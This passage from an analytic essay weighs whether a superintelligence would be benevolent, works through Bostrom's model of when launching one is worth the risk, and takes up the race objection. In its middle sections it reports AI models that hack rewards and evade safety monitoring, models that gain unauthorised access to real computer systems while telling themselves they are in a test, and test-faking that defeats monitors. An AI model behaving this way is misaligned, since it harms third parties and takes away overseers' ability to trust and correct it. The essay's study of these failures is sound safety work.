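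People sometimes change what they fundamentally want, but Dung suggests that the machine's final goal might be more like the need for food or oxygen, which people don't revise. He also suggests that training may fix a machine's goals independently of its reasoning, even if human goals and reasoning are connected. Neither suggestion refutes Railton, whose claim is about what a system must learn to become intelligent at all.

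Olle Häggström has set out an argument that goes further and makes a superintelligence necessarily moral. It has three premises:

- Moral realism is true, so there are objective moral facts.
- People and machines can know these facts.
- Moral internalism is true, so anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.

If moral realism and internalism are both true, a superintelligence would discover what is right and want to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the true share lower.

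Dung's reply works even if all three premises are true. Internalists accept that some people can discuss morality expertly without being moved by it, but say that these people are not making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because they use words like "ought" without fully meaning them. An internalist would say the same of a superintelligence that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone, so internalism doesn't rule out such a machine. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that moral judgement motivates only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Bostrom similarly argues that a system could plan superbly yet lack whatever faculty would let it fully grasp moral facts.

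Müller and Cannon have a different objection to the argument, which they think uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control assumes general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, while the orthogonality thesis assumes instrumental intelligence, which finds the best means to a given goal. Each claim may be true in its own sense of the word, but then the two don't combine into a valid argument.

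A chess program that only searches for moves, for example, has no information about the world beyond the board, so it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it has to realise that it could win more games by getting more electricity or killing its opponents. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can reason this far beyond the game would reason no further. If a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, could work out that world domination would help it win, they see no reason why it couldn't also recognise that domination causes suffering, or that some things matter more than Go.

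Dung can accept that the machine has all these thoughts, because he denies only that they must change what it wants. Müller and Cannon foresaw this reply and answer that anyone who makes it must show that moral insight is possible without moral motivation. They add that the argument then no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. They are right that the reply's assumption needs a defence, but the argument for danger requires only a machine whose reflection leaves its goals in place, and existing goals usually give a machine reasons to keep them.

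That reply is weaker for a machine whose goals are unsettled or in conflict, because reflection might help determine which goals it ends up with. Müller and Cannon add that they could be wrong, and that the stakes make the risk worth investigating.

### Would it feel what others feel?

Pearce (2019) argues in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* that indifference to others' pain is a failure of understanding. A mind that knows everything about pain except what it feels like still lacks knowledge of something real. Pearce compares a complete understanding to mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel sensations that they see others having. Someone who feels your pain as their own can't wantonly hurt you. On this view, selfishness rests on a factual mistake, that one's own perspective is the centre of everything. Evolution favoured this mistake, but a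 "full-spectrum" superintelligence would not make it.

Pearce's argument answers Dung more directly than moral realism does, because the experience of pain would itself supply the motive, without a separate desire to be moral. In a comment on Pearce's essay, Gordon Worley objects that empathy works this way in humans because they use the same mental machinery to model themselves and others. A machine could model other minds separately and predict their pain without feeling any. Even a machine that felt their pain might prefer to shut the feeling off.

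Pearce concedes that an unfeeling machine could be powerful and might convert the world's matter into something else without insight into what it was doing. His argument therefore covers only machines with the right kind of consciousness, and a developer would need to know whether a given machine had it. Even a machine that had it might not protect people as they are now, because Pearce doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want meat-eating humans in that form. He suggests it might turn a person's matter into "a blissful smart angel".

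### Would a loving machine outcompete a selfish one?

Selection might favour kindness even if intelligence doesn't produce it. Cannon doubts that a superintelligence could last without responding to the evolutionary pressures that he thinks have made humans more benevolent. He also asks whether a machine could keep winning at chess or making money after destroying the world that makes these things possible. In its strongest form, the argument is that a mind that identifies with all life would, over millions of years, outlast one that protects only itself, because it has more ways to survive a catastrophe.

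But if the selfish machine removes its rivals in the first decade, the advantages that kindness brings over millions of years never take effect. *The Selfish Machine* adds that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive, and that altruism and cooperation evolve only under specific conditions. Competition between companies and armies could favour machines that are useful to their owners and careless of everyone else. Where cooperation does evolve, it might extend only to other machines with something to offer. As for Cannon's question about self-defeating goals, a machine whose goal is to win chess games does need opponents, but it could build them.

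### What training has done to the motives of present models

None of these arguments settles what goals developers will produce. Dung sees some evidence in reinforcement learning, since researchers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, however pointless. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether training with arbitrary rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

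In an experiment, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which a model had exploited a loophole to earn reward, or could have done so. This is known as reward hacking. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports that the model then tried in simulations to break out of its test environment, attack other systems, change its own reward function and evade safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models misbehaved to a similar degree.

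The comparison includes the same model before the extra training, so it is fairly good evidence that the training changed what the model would do to complete a task. It also shows on a small scale how a capable system can acquire worse motives without anyone intending it. The company had selected bad environments on purpose, but such environments were not rare. When it reviewed the training environments in use in April 2026, it found that more than a tenth had problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings. A more hopeful reading is that developers can find and repair such causes, though Anthropic cautions that reward hacking is not the only source of misaligned behaviour.

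In several incidents in 2026, models acted against instructions outside simulations. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In September it disclosed a fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). All the models ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic adds to its released models.

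A letter from Anthropic to Congress described incidents of this kind as "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Nathan Calvin, in a list of criticisms that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the company later walked this back. By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming poor operational security and two faults in the models: a tendency toward motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

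The models' reasoning supports this mixed diagnosis. In the four cases that Anthropic itself found, the testers had told the models that they had no internet access, so some confusion was understandable. Opus 4.6 considered whether its target might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1 per cent of its blocks of reasoning, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it answered 79 per cent of the time that the target was built for the exercise, and the rest of the time that the target was a real machine but still part of the exercise. Opus 4.6 had also tried eight times to abandon the task.

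Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to excuse. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test* reports that it recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and never stopped of its own accord. In two runs it reasoned its way to the conclusion that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 concluded that its plan was not okay, then reasoned its way to the belief that it was in a simulation. An internal research model did stop itself. None of this looks like malice, but a person who cared about strangers would probably have stopped on realising that those strangers might be real, and most of these models did not.

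Other evidence, however, suggests that such behaviour is rare. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. But most of the transcripts probably gave a model no opportunity for such behaviour, and a Claude reviewer might share the blind spots of the models under review. Anthropic also says that many of the behaviours have changed considerably between model generations.

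In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith gives a reason to expect an AI's good behaviour to last even if its motives are strange. He compares AI motives to image recognition. Image models make mistakes that no human would make when someone alters a picture to fool them, but they can still be reliable enough. Similarly, a mix of alien drives might produce behaviour that stays safe in new situations. Carlsmith finds some comfort in how well current systems already generalise. This is reasonable evidence about situations like today's, but weaker evidence about a situation in which a machine no longer needs people, because no present model has been in one.

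### Telling benevolence from its appearance

A developer who believed that training had succeeded would still have to check. MIRI points out that a system with other goals could fake good behaviour in ordinary tests, and models sometimes notice that they are being tested. Nanda (2025) discusses Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Activation steering (directly adjusting a model's internal activity) was simple and worked better there than more complex methods.

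In the 2026 incidents, some models behaved badly in the real world because they believed, or told themselves, that they were in a test. A model might fake kindness when it suspects a test, or act ruthlessly because it thinks no real people are involved. In either case, testers cannot reliably infer its motives from its behaviour unless they know what it believed about its situation.

Testers have relied heavily on models' written reasoning to find this out, but that method is becoming less dependable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning reveals less about a model's motives when the model can work out more without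 writing it down.

The obvious alternative is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that people are right to be concerned that developers don't understand how their own models work, and he hopes interpretability will succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful. A popular approach looks for combinations of neurons, called features, that correspond to concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and that a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to text with no connection to religion. It also reports that attempts to detect lies with these maps generally did no better than simpler methods. A feature for "cares about people" would presumably be at least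 as hard to identify.

Another method, described in Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. One copy of Claude describes the activity in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the words must have carried most of the information. The method has helped researchers find the training data that made an early version of Opus 4.6 answer English questions in other languages. But a close reconstruction shows only that the second copy could decode the description, and a human reader might take the same words to mean something else.

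Lindsey now puts such practical tools ahead of the team's old goal of explaining neural networks completely. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, but its interpretability team doesn't consider the monitors reliable enough to be the main defence. They are also better suited to catching a particular deception, such as a model planning to cover up what it did, than to certifying that a model is benevolent. Benevolence depends on what the model would want in every situation, including ones that have never occurred.

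How much a passed test should reassure anyone depends mainly on how often a loveless system would fail it. Suppose that benevolent systems always pass, that a share *b* of the systems under test are benevolent, and that the test catches a share *d* of the others. The probability that a system which passes is benevolent is then

b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − d))

If half the systems are benevolent and the test catches 5 per cent of the others, a pass raises the probability that a system is benevolent only from 50 to 51 per cent. The probability rises to 67 per cent if the test catches half of the others, and to 99 per cent if it catches 99 per cent of them. Researchers can measure the detection rate, *d*, only on systems whose faults they already know about, such as the model that Anthropic trained on flawed environments. A superintelligence might hide its motives much better than that model could,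 and the measured rate would then be too high.

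## Bostrom's 2026 calculation of when launching is worth the risk

A developer who can't tell whether a new superintelligence is benevolent still has to decide whether to launch it. Premise 3 of the case against launching is that the expected harm exceeds the benefits forgone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tests a claim of this kind by calculating how much risk would be worth taking. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves out possibilities he thinks most educated people would find outlandish, such as aliens and digital minds with moral status.

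### Launch now or never

Bostrom's simplest model has only two options, launching a superintelligence immediately or never launching one. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left to live, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom supposes that if the launch goes well, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

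Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

which holds as long as x is below about 97 per cent. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The general condition also allows for how good life is. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m₁ the chance after a successful launch. If the yearly chance of dying stays constant at m, life expectancy is 1/m. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. Never launching is then worth q₀/m₀ and a successful launch q₁/m₁, so launching is better if

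x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀)

If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the highest acceptable risk rises from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent in the 1,400-year case, and from 33 to 67 per cent in the 60-year case.

These limits depend almost entirely on how much longer and better life could become. When readers objected on the forum LessWrong, where he had also posted the paper, Bostrom replied that he had picked the 1,400 figure somewhat arbitrarily. He also denied that the model shows a 97 per cent risk to be "acceptable". It shows only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level, and people care about more than life expectancy. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately.

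### Expert estimates of the risk

Most published estimates of the risk are far below 97 per cent. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) put it at 0.38 per cent. But Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods.

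None of these figures is an estimate of x. The surveys are several years old, and AI has improved greatly since. The respondents were also predicting what will happen, including any delays and safety work they expected, whereas x is the risk of launching now. Someone could consistently give 5 per cent as a forecast and 60 per cent as the risk of an immediate launch.

### The risk from a loveless system

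The risk x is again a product, p · k, where p is the chance that the system is loveless and k is the chance that a loveless system kills everyone (assuming that a benevolent one kills nobody). Suppose k is 0.99. Launching a system known to be loveless (p = 1) then carries a risk of 99 per cent, which is over the limit, and reduces life expectancy from 40 years to 14. If there is only an even chance that the system is loveless, the risk is 49.5 per cent and life expectancy rises to about 700 years. On these figures, the model supports the narrow position, which opposes launching a system known to be loveless, but contradicts the broad position that nobody should launch any superintelligence while its motives remain uncertain.

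Bostrom goes further and suggests that the highest tolerable probability of a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) could plausibly be 100 per cent, because such a system might not kill everyone. This would follow if k were below 97 per cent and everyone who survived went on to live for 1,400 years. But a loveless superintelligence that spares people need not cure them. Let c be the chance that it does. Launching a known loveless system then raises life expectancy only if

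(1 − k) · (1400c + 40(1 − c)) > 40

If c is zero, this is impossible, however small the danger. If k is 0.5, c must exceed about 3 per cent. A superintelligence that lacked benevolent motivation but obeyed its operators could easily pass that threshold, since they could order it to work on medicine. One that was pursuing its own project would have no particular reason to do medical work.

Developers who refuse to launch a known loveless system could still launch a better one later. Suppose they waited 30 years and then launched a system with an even chance of being benevolent. About half of the people alive today would have died by then, but the average life expectancy from now, across everyone alive today, would still be about 350 years. The person-affecting view therefore gives a strong reason to refuse a known loveless system whenever a better one is likely to come within a few decades.

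The model also leaves out fates worse than death. On LessWrong, a commenter called cousin_it argued that an AI that served only the powerful might let them keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. If life after a failed launch were as bad as life after a successful one would be good, and lasted just as long, the limit on x would fall from 97 to 49 per cent. This objection is a problem for anyone who hopes for an obedient AI that lacks benevolence, because the kind most likely to provide cures on request would also carry out its owners' cruel orders.

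### How long to wait

In practice, developers can also wait while researchers make a launch safer. Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a constant fraction g each year. If the risk starts at p₀, then after t years it is

P(t) = p₀ · e^(−rt)

where r = −ln(1 − g). A yearly reduction of 10 per cent, for example, gives an r of about 0.105. The years of life that a person can expect if the launch happens at time t are

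E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − P(t)) / m₁

The first term is the expected years of ordinary life before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the years that follow.

It is worth waiting as long as the gain from a little more safety is greater than the cost of the deaths in the meantime. The two are equal when

r · P = m₀ · (1 − P) − m₁

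On the left is the rate at which waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe. On the right is the rate at which people die before a launch that would have succeeded, less a small allowance for the ordinary life they enjoy while waiting. Solving for P gives the risk at which to launch:

P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

In Bostrom's calculation, very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk so little that launching now is worthwhile even when the risk is high. If progress is very fast, it is worth waiting for the risk to fall, but the wait is short. The longest delays are warranted when progress is at an intermediate rate and the risk starts high.

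| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Delay if the risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

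The delays are Bostrom's, except for 31.4 years, which a LessWrong reader calculated from his formula after finding a mistake in the original table. The second column follows from the equation for P* and shows how high the risk can still be at launch under the model, even when waiting reduces it. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the model's best policy is to wait nine years and then launch with a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone.

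The results change a good deal if people care less about the distant future. Bostrom's medium discount rate is 3 per cent a year, at which a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 present years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. The choice of 1,400 years hardly matters at this discount rate, since even endless life would raise the 44 per cent limit only to 45 per cent.

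A better quality of life has the opposite effect. If life after a successful launch is twice as good, the limit goes back up to 72 per cent and the 29-year delay disappears. When the improvement is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people want the better life soon. But however good life would be afterwards, at the 3 per cent discount rate it's better to wait whenever the risk is above about 34 per cent, if safety work reduces that risk by a tenth each year.

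Bostrom also considers people who value extra years less the more they already have. When he uses an estimate of this effect from health economics and keeps the discount rate and the doubled quality of life, the limit falls from 72 to 61 per cent.

A system with an even chance of being loveless is therefore a borderline case, though it seemed well within the limit at first. If k is 0.99, launching it carries a risk of 49.5 per cent, which is too high under discounting alone but acceptable if life would also become twice as good. The case for launching a suspect system thus depends heavily on a guess about how good life with a superintelligence would be.

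### Developing quickly and then pausing

Bostrom sums up his advice to develop quickly and then pause briefly as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He bases it on a model in which safety progress speeds up once the system exists, because researchers can then study it and use its abilities in their work. He assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent for the five years after that, and 2 per cent from then on. The risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years.

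If the system were ready today and the five-year phase reduced the risk by 5 per cent a year, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 per cent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years for 80 per cent or more. If the system were five years away, the best choice could be to hurry. In one such scenario with a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best plan is to skip the five years of preparation, pause for 1.3 years with the finished system, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

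The lengths of these pauses largely repeat the model's assumptions, because 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years are exactly the points at which safety progress slows down in the model. It is reasonable to expect researchers to learn more from a real system than from its predecessors, but Bostrom offers the lengths of the phases only as an illustration.

The assumed burst of safety progress is also most doubtful for a system that lacks benevolent motivation. If researchers use a superintelligence for safety work, it is already acting on the world from inside the company, so the launch has in effect begun. Bostrom recommends increasing a system's capabilities slowly and running it under constraints, which would reduce this danger but not remove it.

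In a further version of the model, developers don't know the risk and test the system as they go. The share of tests a system fails matches its risk, so a system with a risk of 5 per cent fails 5 per cent of its tests. On these assumptions, testing always helps, though sometimes by leading developers to launch sooner. In one scenario, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 per cent. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years and raises the risk slightly. But a superintelligence that lacked benevolent motivation and hid this would pass far more often than its true risk warranted, and developers in the model launch early when a system passes repeatedly.

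Medical progress could also change the best launch date. If progress without superintelligence reduced death rates as much as a successful launch would, the pause for a risk of 50 per cent would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 at a discount rate of 1.5 per cent. One LessWrong reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is, although he admits that it could postpone the best launch date considerably. Bostrom answered that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

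A good date is not enough if people pause in the wrong way. Among the dangers that Bostrom lists, besides those of secret work and a dangerous leap when the pause ends, are these:

- A pause that comes too early looks pointless, and people refuse to pause again when it would help.
- An exemption for national security moves AI work into the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work.
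- Badly written rules produce paperwork that crowds out real safety work.
- A pause prolongs the world's exposure to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced.

Bostrom thinks the least risky way to pause is for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no enforcement and is less likely to become permanent, but he notes that the leaders are currently only a few months ahead. A government moratorium could last longer. He thinks the risk of it becoming permanent is greater if a popular movement against AI brings it about, and greater still if the prohibition is worldwide, because the work could not continue anywhere. He is more open to a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify compliance.

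A LessWrong commenter objected that many of these dangers are ways for a pause to fail, and so don't count against one that works. The objection is fair, but anyone who calls for a pause has to consider the chance of getting a bad one. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of the dangers are, so his list can't show that attempting a pause is worse than not attempting one, and he doesn't claim it does.

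### Whether waiting makes a launch safer

Bostrom's timing model assumes that safety improves while developers wait. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, argues that waiting would also delay that improvement. He was responding to Bostrom's earlier view that humanity should put off human-level AI until it knows how to control a superintelligence.

Agar distinguishes unsolved technical problems that people can reasonably expect to solve from those they can't. In 2016, nobody could make a car battery with a range of 600 kilometres, but engineers knew roughly where the solution would come from, so planners could count on it. Nobody has a similar idea of how to bring a live Tyrannosaurus from the past, so it would make no sense to start building a cage for one. Agar thinks controlling a superintelligence is like the battery problem, because the solution will come from progress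 in AI itself.

Agar also accuses Bostrom of confusing two claims, only the second of which would justify delay. He accepts the first, that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that formed the goal of exterminating humanity. He denies the second, that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence with such a goal, because he expects machines to become capable of planning and acting in the world only gradually. His example is Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city, but it couldn't plan a trip there, and people could switch it off.

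Agar has a point that some safety research needs advanced systems to study, and Bostrom's own model of a pause relies on the same idea. But the comparison with batteries is weak. Engineers can test many bad batteries and learn from each, whereas the first uncontrolled superintelligence might leave no chance to try again. Planners who count on a better battery also lose little if it arrives late. Since Agar wrote, machines have also learned to plan and act. In the 2026 incidents at Anthropic, models broke into real computer systems while carrying out a task, which suggests that machines can become able to act before people can reliably control them.

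Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne make almost the opposite argument in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024). They argue that safety work itself may increase the eventual damage. Their argument has three assumptions:

- Any AI system will fail sooner or later.
- The more powerful a system is when it fails, the more harm it does.
- Safety measures let a system become more powerful before it fails.

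If all three are true, safety work is like equipment that helps a climber get higher up a cliff before an inevitable fall. Without the equipment, the climber would have slipped near the bottom and survived.

The third assumption is plausible, since a company is more willing to expand a system that seems to behave well. A safety method that works only on weaker systems could therefore hide a loveless motive until the system was strong enough to act on it. But the argument depends mostly on the first assumption, which Agar rejects. If researchers can make failure permanently unlikely, they can prevent the fall altogether. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that safety would have to be close to perfect, because even a small chance of failure adds up over time.

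The argument applies best to systems of intermediate power, whose failures people could survive and learn from. More power can hardly worsen a failure that would already kill everyone. If the argument is right, it undermines Bostrom's hope that waiting for more safety work will make a launch worth the risk. It doesn't support launching a superintelligence early, and on its assumptions the safest course would be to stop building more powerful systems.

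### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's paper surprised many readers because his earlier work had made the welfare of future people central to the debate. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he considers what a utilitarian should do about the enormous number of people who could live if humanity settled other galaxies. Delay wastes resources that could have supported many lives, but galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a year's delay loses only a billionth of it, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years.

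The two papers don't contradict each other, because each works out what follows from a different moral view. In 2003, Bostrom had already written that utilitarians who count only actual people should accept a modified version of his conclusion. But the difference in practice is enormous. Suppose that all that matters is whether humanity reaches a good future. Deaths from old age then drop out of the timing model, and the cost of waiting is the risk that something else destroys humanity first. If that risk is h a year, the best time to launch is when

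P = h / (h + r)

If h is 0.1 per cent a year, a purely illustrative value, and safety progress is 10 per cent a year, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 0.9 per cent, whereas the person-affecting model accepts 19 per cent. Starting from a risk of 50 per cent, this means waiting 38 years, compared with nine under the person-affecting model. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the same two dangers and was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks.

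Even a small concern for future people also lengthens the delays considerably. One LessWrong reader recalculated Bostrom's first table of delays for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months, and could still expect to live about 1,000 years. Every delay in the table became at least four years longer.

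The commenter habryka compared the person-affecting view to that of a sociopath who would let any number of other people die to avoid dying. This is unfair, since a person-affecting view can give equal weight to everyone alive. He also argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. This argument is better, since the view would allow every generation to risk all later ones for a chance at its own survival.

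Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold this view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics and wants to know what that part implies. He also argued that voters and governments care far more about living citizens than about possible people in future ages, and pointed out that they often leave their successors with large debts. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding human extinction as long as everyone alive is happy. Habryka's point is stronger, because the only harm from extinction in the paper's model is the deaths of people now living.

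Some people reject the importance of future generations for a different reason. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the special moral weight many thinkers give to extinction to *Astronomical Waste*. On LessWrong, another critic complained that if more than 10²³ potential people count, the billions alive today hardly count at all. This is a good objection to giving every possible person full weight, but not to giving them some weight, which is enough to lengthen the delays considerably.

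### Who takes the risk and who benefits

Even people who care only about those alive today might reject Bostrom's calculation. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that it counts people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He thinks the average person, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, wouldn't say 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent, and would dismiss the question as absurd.

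Jan Kulveit made a similar objection on LessWrong. He argued that people want their children to live happily and the world not to end, and that a calculation in years of life leaves most of this out. Bostrom considers concern for relatives but expects its effects roughly to cancel out, because old people may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want to hurry for their grandparents'. He told Kulveit that the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction, which he had set aside.

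Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He admits that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks that a launch should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population. The comparison with surgery is misleading because, unlike a patient who chooses a dangerous operation, a developer who launches a superintelligence risks everyone's life.

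Kulveit also objected that the analysis leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner instead of the patient. Bostrom answered that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever makes it, and that the actual decision will probably not come from an ideal or fully legitimate process. His answer defends the calculation, but it doesn't justify a developer acting on it without asking the public, most of whom would refuse if Häggström is right about public opinion.

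Bostrom says that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and can't wait as long, so an earlier launch suits them better than it suits the young and comfortable. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories recommend, the best launch date is earlier. The view that about 70 years make a full life and that further years add little would instead favour the young and a later launch, but Bostrom thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now tend to come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

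The argument that an early launch helps the poor assumes that they would get the treatment. A LessWrong reader asked what would happen if only billionaires lived for 1,400 years. Suppose that a share s of the population gets the new medicine and everyone else keeps the usual 40 years. The condition for launching becomes

(1 − x) · (1400s + 40(1 − s)) > 40

If a tenth of the population benefits, the limit on x falls from 97 to 77 per cent. If one person in a hundred does, it falls to 25 per cent. Even that limit is misleading because it is based on an average, and 99 people in every hundred would face the danger and gain nothing. Bostrom acknowledges that his simplest model ignores distribution, and he leaves the question of who would benefit outside the paper's scope. A benevolent superintelligence might insist on sharing the medicine, whereas one without benevolent motivation that obeyed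 its owners would share it only if they told it to.

Another reader cited a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. A launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone would then be equivalent to one that certainly killed 97 per cent of people and gave the rest 1,400 years of life. Nearly everyone would find the second launch monstrous, and the reader argued that the first is worse because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers are the same. He also noted that some egalitarians object to outcomes in which some people die and others live for centuries, even if everyone had an equal chance beforehand. Both distinctions are reasonable, but the first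 does less to justify a developer who believes the risk is very high and launches anyway, because that developer would be doing more than allowing progress to continue.

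## A model of two rival states choosing to race or pause

A state that refuses to launch a superintelligence can't stop a rival from launching one. Critics of restraint conclude that refusing only helps the rival win. This race objection concerns premise 4, that refusing is feasible and leaves the world safer than the alternatives.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligent systems to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the technological advantage that let an American-led coalition destroy the Iraqi army in a hundred-hour ground war in 1991. Even nuclear weapons might not protect the state that fell behind, since swarms of tiny drones could find and disable them. If a dictator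 won, perfectly obedient machines could police the population and make the dictatorship permanent.

Aschenbrenner takes the dangers of superintelligence seriously, but he calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that the arms control of the 1980s was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building more gained little, whereas a secret crash programme to build superintelligence could bring a decisive advantage within months. He would prefer that the United States and its allies build a lead of about two years, use part of it to work on safety, and offer China a deal once they are clearly going to win.

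James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made a similar objection to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. He wrote that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed out that the head of Alibaba had just announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (2026), he asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had been the one to unveil a powerful AI in late 2022.

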